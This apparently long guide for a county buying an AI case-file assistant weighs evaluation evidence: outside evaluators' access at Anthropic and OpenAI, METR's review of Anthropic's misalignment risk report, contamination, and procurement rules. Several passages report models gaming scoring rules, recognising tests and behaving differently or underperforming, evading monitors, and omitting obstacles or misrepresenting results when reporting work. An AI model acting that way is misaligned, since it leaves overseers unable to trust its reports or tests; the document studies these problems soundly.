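NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, another Reuters story, describes three tiers of outside evaluators. First-tier evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. METR is in the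 third tier, with similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. "Evaluated by an independent partner of Anthropic" could therefore refer to any of these three quite different arrangements.

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists each firm's tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's, although it will also publish findings.

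The terms for two of these evaluators are public in enough detail to compare.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None; developers supply access and tokens | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and desks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, for six METR staff | A few models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents, for six weeks |
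| Limits on access | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | OpenAI decides on each further request; Transluce will publish the answers |
| Control of the text | No veto for Anthropic | Transluce has editorial control |
| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed beforehand | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Reply to redactions | METR may dispute them publicly without revealing the content | Transluce may disclose that they affected its conclusions |
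| Results it cannot publish | Only what the redaction categories cover | Anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR bars its staff who work with Anthropic on other projects from seeing what the embedded team learns. At OpenAI, Transluce's full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access.

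OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics soon said the assessors had less than that. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

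Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought people should welcome the programme, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but also point out that it breaks Altman's pledge. That seems fair. The programme's better terms concern openness about limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a team of six for four months and called Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work essential. Mowshowitz also quotes a term that stops OpenAI from redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

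CAISI's position is different because a government pays for it. In August 2024, NIST announced that the institute that later became CAISI had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, giving it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements covered research, testing and safety feedback to the companies, so a buyer has no assurance of seeing a report. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a wider voluntary framework, with government access up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A supplier may therefore truthfully tell a county that the government tested its model, and the county may have no way to learn the results.

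CAISI could publish its DeepSeek scores without asking anyone because DeepSeek's weights are free to download. Similarly, METR lists 12 of its 15 evaluations as partnerships with the developer, and the three done without company involvement were all of Chinese models from DeepSeek or Qwen. An outsider who wants to test a closed model independently of the supplier can buy ordinary API access after release, but cannot see the model's raw reasoning or switch off the supplier's filters.

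### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on its models as of July. The company had raised its risk rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low", as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, which could have catastrophic results.

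The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the chain of claims behind its argument. Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It also argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe undiscovered misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. If misalignment did cause trouble, Anthropic says monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage, though it is less sure of this for undiscovered misalignment.

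Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on October 20. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Of the claims in Anthropic's chain, they accepted something close to the first and were unconvinced by much of the rest.

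They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. The second criticism is more damaging, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader initially sees a 20 percent chance that the risk is high. If the methods produce a "low" result in 95 percent of cases where the risk is low, but also in 60 percent of cases where it is high, a "low" result reduces the reader's estimate only to about 14 percent. If they produced a "low" result in just 5 percent of high-risk cases, the same result would reduce the estimate to about 1 percent.

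METR's reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public report would have been too reassured. When a report has redactions, a buyer can usefully ask the evaluator whether the missing material makes the supplier look better or worse. An evaluator can often answer that without revealing the material.

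The terms of this review were weak. METR described it as relatively lightweight because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes to wording and method that did not affect the conclusions. So an evaluator can publish severe criticism under weak terms if the supplier allows it. But readers learned about the veto only because METR disclosed it, and they would not have heard of the review if Anthropic had blocked it. METR expects different terms for later work.

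METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed based on that alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

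A supplier could accurately summarize all three reviews in a brochure as "METR agrees that the risk is low." A buyer who read only that line would not learn that METR's agreement rests largely on the models' limited capability, a reassurance that soon goes out of date. Anthropic has released newer models since the July cut-off, including Claude Opus 5.5.

Buyers can learn from this episode that when Anthropic calls a risk low, the judgement may be right for reasons other than the ones it gives, and that its public evidence on monitoring may be more favourable than its private evidence. A supplier that overrates its monitoring might also be slow to notice a fault and warn customers, although METR did not study that.

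The episode provides almost no evidence about whether the county's assistant can summarise case files. Anthropic's analysis focuses on models at work inside Anthropic, because the company judged catastrophic harm from outside use less likely. An assistant that misstates a benefit rate in one letter out of 25 poses no catastrophic risk but could still be useless to the department. A different model with a worse risk review might make fewer such errors. The county should use METR's findings to decide how far to trust the supplier's claims, and use other evidence to judge how well the assistant does the task.

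### The developers' case for limited access

Developers accept outside testing but want to set its bounds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made the case in Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It gives outside assessors three jobs:

- Confirmation, in which they check the developer's own work by rerunning tests, reviewing the methods, or examining how the developer reasons from results to a safety claim.
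- Robustness, in which they test the same claims with methods of their own.
- Supplementation, in which they lend the developer expertise or staff it lacks.

METR's October review was confirmation of the last kind, because it examined reasoning and ran no tests. Apollo's pilot is mostly robustness work, and Goodfire's is closer to supplementation.

The Forum holds that outside assessors complement internal teams but cannot replace them, because the people who built a system know it best. It adds that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work, and that a developer should match the depth of testing to the danger. A targeted check may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. Rerunning a test is expensive and requires full documentation and nearly the same model version. It can reveal problems such as a mistake in the original setup or a score that depends on small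 changes in wording, but it sometimes requires details that a company cannot safely share.

Security is a serious reason for limits on evaluators. They often work for several developers, and a person who has seen one company's training methods could reveal them to a rival. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having employees observe evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once.

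Critics reply that the developer decides who the outside assessors are, when they look, and how deeply. The information a company most wants to protect is often what an assessor needs to judge the risk. Anthropic, for example, cut the analysis of possible bottlenecks from METR's November estimate, though readers would need it to predict how fast Anthropic's models will improve. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about limits and redactions. None of this would require developers to hand over model architecture.

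The Forum's argument justifies limiting what assessors see and which sensitive details are published. It is a much weaker reason to let the developer choose the assessor or approve the conclusions, because redaction could protect the same secrets. A narrow assessment is useful to a buyer if the report states the limits of what was assessed.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, and a buyer can ask the same five questions about them. The law applies to developers of the largest models, so it will not require a test of a reseller's case-file assistant.

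### Ranking evidence by its source

When two pieces of evidence are equally relevant and equally well made, a buyer should usually prefer the one whose source has less reason to make the product look good. On that basis, the order from weakest to strongest is as follows.

| Source | Reason for its place |
|---|---|
| Supplier's claim | The buyer has nothing to check |
| Supplier's reproducible test | The supplier chose the test, but others can rerun it and expose an error |
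| Hired tester | Someone else ran the test, but the client may have shaped the questions or the text |
| Unpaid outside tester | No fee is at stake, though future access may be |
| Buyer's own test | The buyer picks the tasks and the configuration, and sees every failure |

Under OMB's guidance, federal agencies often work from the second row or the first.

The order reflects incentives, and a source with good incentives can still run a bad test. A buyer's own test is often too small. If the county tries the assistant on 30 files and gets 27 good summaries, the 95 percent interval runs from 74 to 97 percent, which is too wide to help choose between two decent products. A supplier's test on 2,000 similar files, with the questions and settings open to inspection, would distinguish them better. Few counties can write inventive hidden-instruction attacks, so a specialist that the supplier hired,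 such as Gray Swan, will probably find weaknesses the county would miss.

Less independent testers can also have better access to the model. An embedded team that uses the developer's desks and computers can read a model's raw reasoning, which an unpaid academic with an API account cannot. The embedded team may therefore have better evidence on whether the model behaves differently when a task looks like a test.

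Statements against a supplier's own interest deserve more weight than their row suggests. For instance, OpenAI had no commercial reason to exaggerate Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions, but its claim that a product is safe needs much more support. Likewise, when a supplier can veto publication, a published unfavourable finding is more convincing than a favourable one.

The ranking fails most often when the test is a poor match for the intended use. Suppose a university laboratory, unpaid and free to publish, reports that a model solves 90 percent of programming tasks in English. The supplier reports that its product, with its own prompt and filters, made a serious error in 6 of 400 summaries of Vietnamese case notes, and offers the notes, prompts and marking guide for inspection. The university ranks two rows higher, but only the supplier's test is relevant to the county's work. The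 county should read the supplier's report first, pick 40 of the 400 summaries at random, and have its own Vietnamese-speaking caseworkers re-mark them.

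## Why good test results may not carry over to real use

The assistant could still do badly in the county's offices even if the laboratory tested the exact version on offer, described its method in full, gave honest intervals, took no money from the supplier and kept control of its text. The report describes how the model did on a set of test items, and whether that result also holds at work is a question of external validity. Results usually fail to carry over because the test measured an easier stand-in for the job, the questions were in the model's training data, the model behaved differently because it detected the test, or staff and office routines changed the outcome.

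### Stand-ins for the job

Testers prefer tasks that fit in a prompt and are quick to mark, but few jobs consist of such tasks. The Remote Labor Index is more realistic than most tests because it uses real freelance projects. But according to Epoch AI's *what do economic value benchmarks tell us*, it includes only projects whose output graders can judge by eye, so it leans towards multimedia work.

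According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the AI industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis has criticised GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, because its prompts contain every detail the model needs. In most office jobs, gathering those details is a large part of the work. SemiAnalysis built its own test, GDPx, around simulated workplaces. In the finance example, the model has to find the facts of a mock company purchase among about 2,000 files. When SemiAnalysis released GDPx on November 2, the best model completed 12 percent of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

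Testers reasonably use stand-in tasks because whole jobs are hard to grade. On a subset of GDPval, human experts agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time. But using stand-ins biases the results in AI's favour. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests that can be graded automatically favour clear-cut tasks, and that data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI show it handling much shorter tasks than benchmark trends suggest. Some of that gap may arise because staff give AI vaguer or harder work than test designers would, but a buyer would still face it because its own staff will do the same.

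A model can also satisfy a test's scoring rule without doing the task. Gray Swan measured how often models did this across 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports rates of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9 percent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A buyer can't subtract these rates from a score on another test, because each test has its own loopholes. But they show that two models with equal scores may have reached them in very different ways.

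The buyer can remedy this by listing what staff do before and after the step that the test covers. For the county, that includes finding the right letters, noticing that one is missing, and deciding what a supervisor needs to know. The report provides no evidence about any step that the laboratory did for the model, such as choosing the documents. The buyer then needs a test of the whole task, marked as a supervisor would mark it.

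### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has built a test of this kind from its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (summarised in Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a rubric listing the points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

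Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65 percent each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still consider this a failure, since Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the outputs had a person submitted it. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small trial on other models, it allowed them so few tokens that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and then presented those empty runs as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a cluttered graph, whereas Epoch's designer drew a clean one. The models generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that required judgement.

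In the round Epoch published on November 17, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Graders marked the work by hand, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor when analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which matters if a supplier proposes to let a model grade itself.

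The 17-point gap is surprising because the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Fable 5.2's score of 174 set a record when Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced it in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch measured both the tie on benchmarks and the gap on work in the same month. The most likely explanation is that benchmarks mostly contain clearly defined tasks, and the two models differ more on tasks that are less clearly defined.

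Epoch removed a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, after Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time. This suits a test meant to track progress, but it means the study's "none on any task" result is partly due to the test's design. An organisation whose work included many basic charts would get a more favourable result.

The number of tasks is also small. If the November round again had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95 percent interval for the average gap would be about 17 ± 13 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, it would be 17 ± 20, and the gap could be due to chance. Epoch's staff were grading models that could replace them, which might have made them strict but would not explain why they preferred one model to another.

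### Buying from leaderboards

A buyer comparing these two models could find a published test to support almost any choice.

| Test | How GPT-6.2 Astra compares with Claude Fable 5.2 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Roughly tied | Zvi |
| Epoch's own work | 17 points behind | Hong |
| Agents' Last Exam | 5.5 points ahead, on OpenAI's figures and unequal sets of tasks | IBTimes UK |
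| Harvey LAB-AA (legal assignments) | Passes more than twice as often, on OpenAI's figures | IBTimes UK |

The GDPx ranking also reverses Epoch's. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. The test has 206 tasks from 14 specialist partners, far more than Epoch's, but it is still of little use to a county because SemiAnalysis deliberately left out government. It chose the fields where it expects frontier AI to matter most.

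An overall rank also depends on which tests the publisher includes. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, revised its index soon after GPT-6 Astra came out. Fable 5.1 first led Astra by 66 points to 61. Four days later, with a new mix of tests, it led by 57 to 55, and three days after that the two tied at 53. An agency that signed a contract because of the five-point lead would have seen that lead disappear within a week. At the tie, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63, and Fable was better at knowledge work while Astra was better at automating workflows. Those differences would have been a better basis for choosing than the rank. Similar differences are not visible in the overall score on Epoch's index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points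 overall but trailed it by three on programming.

Leaderboards are still good enough for making a shortlist, because a model that scores far below the leaders on every index is unlikely to be the best at casework. But the order of the top few models is almost no help in predicting which will work best in a particular office, so a buyer should choose among them based on price, contract terms and its own test.

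Epoch's ranking generalises no better than anyone else's. Epoch is a small research group that writes about AI and has little in common with a benefits office, so the 17 points are almost no guide to which model would summarise case files better. The broader pattern probably does transfer, since Epoch, SemiAnalysis and Naam all find that models do worse on messy work than on tidy tests. How much worse depends on the standard the buyer sets. MIT Sloan describes a study with more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers, in which AI did a "minimally sufficient" job on roughly 50 to 75 percent of text tasks without edits. Epoch required the quality it expects of its own employees, and no output passed. A county therefore has to decide which standard it means before it uses either figure.

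### Contamination and tests on sealed data

Contamination can mislead buyers even if the evaluator did everything right, because it happens when test questions get into the developer's training data. People copy public test questions into forums, study guides and code repositories, and developers collect text from all of them. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,000 new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Some families of models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the best models of the time scored nearly the same on both sets.

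Under simple assumptions, it is easy to work out how much memorised answers raise a model's score. If a model can solve a share p of questions without memorisation, and has memorised the answers to a share c, it scores c + (1 − c)p. A model that can solve 60 percent of questions and has memorised a quarter of the answers scores 25 + 0.75 × 60, or 70 percent. A tester can also use the formula to estimate how much a model has memorised. If a model gets 70 percent on public questions and 60 percent on new ones of the same difficulty, the 10-point gap is a quarter of the 40 points it had left to gain, so it has probably memorised about a quarter of the public set. This estimate depends on the two sets being equally difficult, which testers have to establish separately, for example by giving both sets to people.

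Publishers now keep more of their test questions private. Artificial Analysis raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20 to 45 percent over three revisions. But testing a closed model through its API sends every question to the developer's servers. A question stays secret from the developer only if the model is run where the questions are stored.

NIST built its AITE programme, a test environment that opened this summer, for this purpose. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST posts everyone's results on the programme's website and treats submitted models and data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. It plans four phases of growth and will accept very few outside tests in the current one, so an agency with a good set of case files may have to wait.

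NIST warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. It says that results from only a few datasets do not generalise, although they may do so to some extent, in some circumstances, once there are many datasets. The same warning would apply to almost any benchmark. Sealing the data removes one cause of inflated scores, but a sealed test of genomics, one of the programme's first subjects, does not show how well a product handles casework. NIST adds that a published result is not an endorsement of the product.

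A county can get much of the benefit of a private test by using its own closed case files. These have never been on the internet, so no model should have trained on them, and staff already know how the cases turned out. The county should remove personal details and use an account whose terms forbid training on customer data. It should also keep some files back for the next version of the product, because a test becomes less secret each time it is reused with the same supplier.

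### When the model recognises a test

Language models behave differently in some tests, much as people drive more carefully when they see a police car, and they have become good at recognizing tests. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that it was being tested and told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about it. A year later, Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, as quoted by Zvi.

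These figures cover only cases where a model writes that it recognises a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI revised its GPT-6 Astra card in September to stress that it was measuring only what the model puts into words there. The card distinguishes "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, from "oversight gaming", in which it also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Neither count includes a model that recognises a test without writing so.

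A model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only when it detects signs of being tested both produce clean test results. A buyer can't tell from those results which kind of model they have, and repeating the same test won't help.

A rough calculation shows how much test recognition can matter. The laboratory's 300 trials without a serious failure put the failure rate below about 1 percent. If, in the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, only the trials it did not recognise are evidence about real use. If it recognised 41 percent of the trials, 177 remain, and the upper limit rises to 1.7 percent. If it recognised 95 percent, only 15 remain, and the true rate in real use could be as high as 18 percent. This worst case may well be far too pessimistic, because a model that recognises a test often behaves no differently, and in real use it may mistake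 ordinary work for a test and behave just as well. But nobody can work out the true rate from the test results.

A model that recognizes a test can also score below its ability. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores fell slightly on some of OpenAI's biological tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Zvi's best guess is that the model recognized OpenAI's tests as tests and underperformed, on purpose or by habit. But the two sets of tests differed and may have measured different skills. OpenAI did find that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without its monitors detecting it, though those tests pushed the model to evade the monitors.

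A statement like "we observed no unauthorised actions" is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. OpenAI added a similar caution to the Astra card, which now says that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The effect on accuracy is probably much smaller, since there is little reason to expect a model to summarise letters worse for a caseworker than for a tester. The county should therefore be most sceptical of findings about conduct, such as whether the assistant sends email without permission.

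Tests that resemble ordinary work give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence than an invented scenario with an exposed password, though a replay can also contain clues, such as tools that respond oddly. A buyer can ask the evaluator how often the model mentioned being tested, and whether it behaved worse in runs where it did not. If so, those runs are the better guide. This check is becoming less reliable, because OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. A model may recognise any test as a test, so findings about conduct also need to be backed by monitoring of real use.

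### Staff and office routines

Most tests measure a model alone, but in most offices people work with the model. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford published a study in which about 1,300 members of the public read descriptions of medical problems, then tried to identify possible conditions and decide where to seek help. Language models given the full descriptions identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would. Some participants left out important symptoms, and others ignored good advice. The models were from 2024, and newer ones probably ask better questions, but testing the models alone did not reveal the problem.

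Results in real use also depend on how well staff catch the model's mistakes, and they may catch a smaller share as the model improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant makes a mistake in 4 percent of summaries and caseworkers catch three quarters of them, so 1 percent of summaries go out wrong. A new version makes mistakes in 2 percent, but caseworkers have come to trust it, read faster and catch 40 percent of them, so 1.2 percent go out wrong. A laboratory testing the model alone would correctly report that its error rate had halved, even though more wrong summaries now go out.

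Staff can check only what the system shows them. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. If the assistant can't open one of a family's letters and leaves that out of its summary, the caseworker has no reason to look for the letter.

The same model can also perform differently depending on the software around it. ShellBench tests agents on personal tasks amid emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 when both ran in an environment called Pi but lost to it in Claude Code. Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded 56 percent of the time in Pi and 38.1 percent in Claude Code. The researchers did not test the companies' own consumer products, so even these fairly realistic results may not describe what customers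 get. About 10 percent of the attempts that got the right result still broke a safety requirement, which an accuracy score would miss.

The remedy is to compare staff using the system with staff working without it, but this takes a lot of staff time. Suppose 6 percent of letters contain a mistake today and the county wants to know whether the assistant cuts that to 3 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, it needs about 750 letters in each group. At ten letters a day, those 1,500 letters would take one caseworker 150 working days, not counting the time to mark them. A large saving in time could be detected with far fewer letters, so a small county might measure speed in its trial and look for errors by checking samples over a longer period.

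### Tests closer to real use

NIST has tried a shared version of testing with people in its ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) programme, which began in 2024. Its report AI 700-2 describes a pilot that combined ordinary model testing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model fail) and field testing, in which people used the applications much as customers would. The scenarios were modest: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals, and suggesting travel routes and places to visit. NIST combined the testers' impressions with labels that assessors attached to the conversations.

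Field testing catches failures that come from how people phrase things, follow up or misunderstand. It costs much more than a benchmark, because someone has to recruit the testers and read and label what they did. The results are also harder to compare, because no two testers hold the same conversation and a difference between two applications may come from their testers. Results from three consumer scenarios are weak evidence of how an application would perform in a benefits office.

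A buyer could instead design a test around its own use. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), a draft published in August 2026, describes a method for doing so. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST took comments on the draft, including from procurement specialists, until October 6. The framework has four stages for turning an organisation's goals into an assessment. Systems go through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks", the parts of what the organisation wants to measure. For the county, an event might be a morning in which caseworkers use the assistant on real but closed cases. A tool might be a questionnaire or a program that searches the logs, and the blocks might include accuracy and whether staff noticed errors.

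The county would learn a lot about its own use from such an assessment, but it could hardly compare its results with those of a neighbouring county that used different events, because the scores would be on different scales. Counties that buy similar products could share a few events and add their own, which would allow some comparison and split the cost of design. The draft allows this but does not require it.

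Open-world evaluations come closest to real conditions. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers who measured agents' reliability, argued for them with colleagues in 2026. Testers give an agent a few long, messy tasks in the real world and study closely what it did, instead of automatically scoring hundreds of short tasks. Anthropic's 2025 trial, in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month, fits this description. The model found suppliers and took orders, but it sold some goods at a loss and staff talked it into discounts, a weakness that a retail exam would not have revealed.

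One such trial shows that something can happen, but not how often. People have to supervise the trial, step in if the agent is about to do damage, and read long logs afterwards. Whether they helped the agent too much is a matter of judgement. Nobody can repeat the trial exactly, because the customers, websites and prices will have changed. A buyer choosing between two products would learn little from one trial of each. The trials are more useful once the choice is made, because the county can learn from a single failure which permission to withhold.

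## How buyers request and score evaluation evidence

A buyer that wants test results to influence a purchase has to ask for them in the call for bids. Bidders answer the questions in the call, and the buyer's evaluators can usually award points only under the criteria it lists. Because the county's call never mentioned test results, the county could have an excellent independent report on one bidder's assistant and still be unable to count it.

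### What US federal agencies must request

Two memorandums from the White House Office of Management and Budget govern most federal purchases of language models. M-26-04, from December 2025, covers the documents vendors hand over. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers testing and contract terms, and applies to calls for bids issued from the end of September 2025. Some of their rules are more binding than others.

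| Stage | What the agency does | Force | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market research | Seeks demonstrations and tests in conditions close to real use | Should, where practicable | M-25-22 |
| Call for bids | Requests the use policy, cards, user resources and feedback channel | Must | M-26-04 |
| Call for bids | Requests more, including the vendor's own bias tests and benchmark scores | May | M-26-04 |
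| Comparing offers | Tests the proposed systems | Must, "to the greatest extent practicable" | M-25-22 |
| Contract | Secures the right to monitor and evaluate the system regularly | Must | M-25-22 |
| After award | Uses data it has defined itself in any independent evaluation | Must | M-25-22 |
| After award | Keeps that data from the vendor | Should | M-25-22 |
| After award | Lets the vendor do the testing instead | May, under close monitoring | M-25-22 |

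An agency can comply with both memorandums, including the testing duties in M-25-22, without ever seeing a report by anyone except the vendor and its own staff.

OMB wants any extra requests under M-26-04 to stay close to the memorandum's two concerns, truthfulness and political neutrality. The optional list includes how the developer trained the model to give factual answers, which outputs its filters block, and whether any training happened outside the United States. One of the least prominent items, a tool for comparing several models' outputs, is probably the most useful to a buyer because an agency can run its own files through it.

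OMB also says that agencies should, where practicable, avoid compelling vendors to disclose sensitive technical data, such as model weights. A developer that had to give its weights to every customer would probably stop bidding, and the weights wouldn't help a team decide whether summaries are accurate. The limit does little harm if agencies apply it only to data like weights. But "sensitive technical data" is not clearly defined, and a vendor could stretch it to cover test prompts and settings. Nobody can interpret a score without those, so an agency should state in the call that bidders must disclose them.

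M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it, so an agency signing a three-year contract this winter should write the disclosure duties into the contract instead of referring to the memorandum.

### What vendors write when local governments ask

None of these rules is binding on counties. Local governments have their own form, the AI FactSheet, created by the GovAI Coalition. The coalition is a group of US state and local governments that formed in 2023 and now has more than 600 member organisations. Vendors answer 23 open questions about a product's purpose, training data, performance, independent evaluations and governance, and the coalition keeps a searchable registry of the responses.

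Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers separately scored each form on four topics, from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and then settled their disagreements. Vendors scored best on the product's purpose, where 16 forms got a 3. On training data, 22 forms got a 1. One vendor had written only that it used "tens of thousands of images".

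Vendors gave equally little detail about performance. Twenty-one forms contained no results, though 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy. Others gave a figure without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Without the number of test cases, a buyer can't work out a confidence interval for that figure. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset. Some answered the performance question with savings, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A buyer would want to know this, but it doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

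The interviews help explain the gaps. Vendors treat anything they send to a government as public because competitors can obtain it through public records laws, and one described its methods as "our edge". Many vendors build on another company's model and don't know what went into it. Others saw the form as advertising, which is understandable because it appears in a public catalogue. Some officials shared that view. A city finance specialist wanted to know how a product would solve the problem, but not how it worked. The coalition's reviewers mostly check whether a form is complete.

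Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet is useful for starting a conversation but a poor basis for judging quality. They advise the coalition against certifying products on FactSheet answers alone, and recommend that governments add independent audits, trial runs or their own tests. A vague answer can still prompt useful questions. For example, one vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", so a buyer could ask who reviews the output, how much they read, and how often they change it.

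The researchers volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders, so their criticism of the form is more credible, but their favorable view of it as a conversation starter is somewhat less credible. They did not check whether agencies that used the form to start conversations bought better products. The sample probably makes vendors in general look better than they are, because companies that avoid disclosure are unlikely to fill in a voluntary form.

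Buyers can get more out of similar questions by replacing open text boxes, which invite marketing, with specific fields such as "number of test cases", where a missing answer is obvious. The county could ask how many cases the vendor used, where they came from, who marked them, and how many the product got wrong. It could accept the answers under a confidentiality agreement as far as its records law allows.

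### Testing offers before the award

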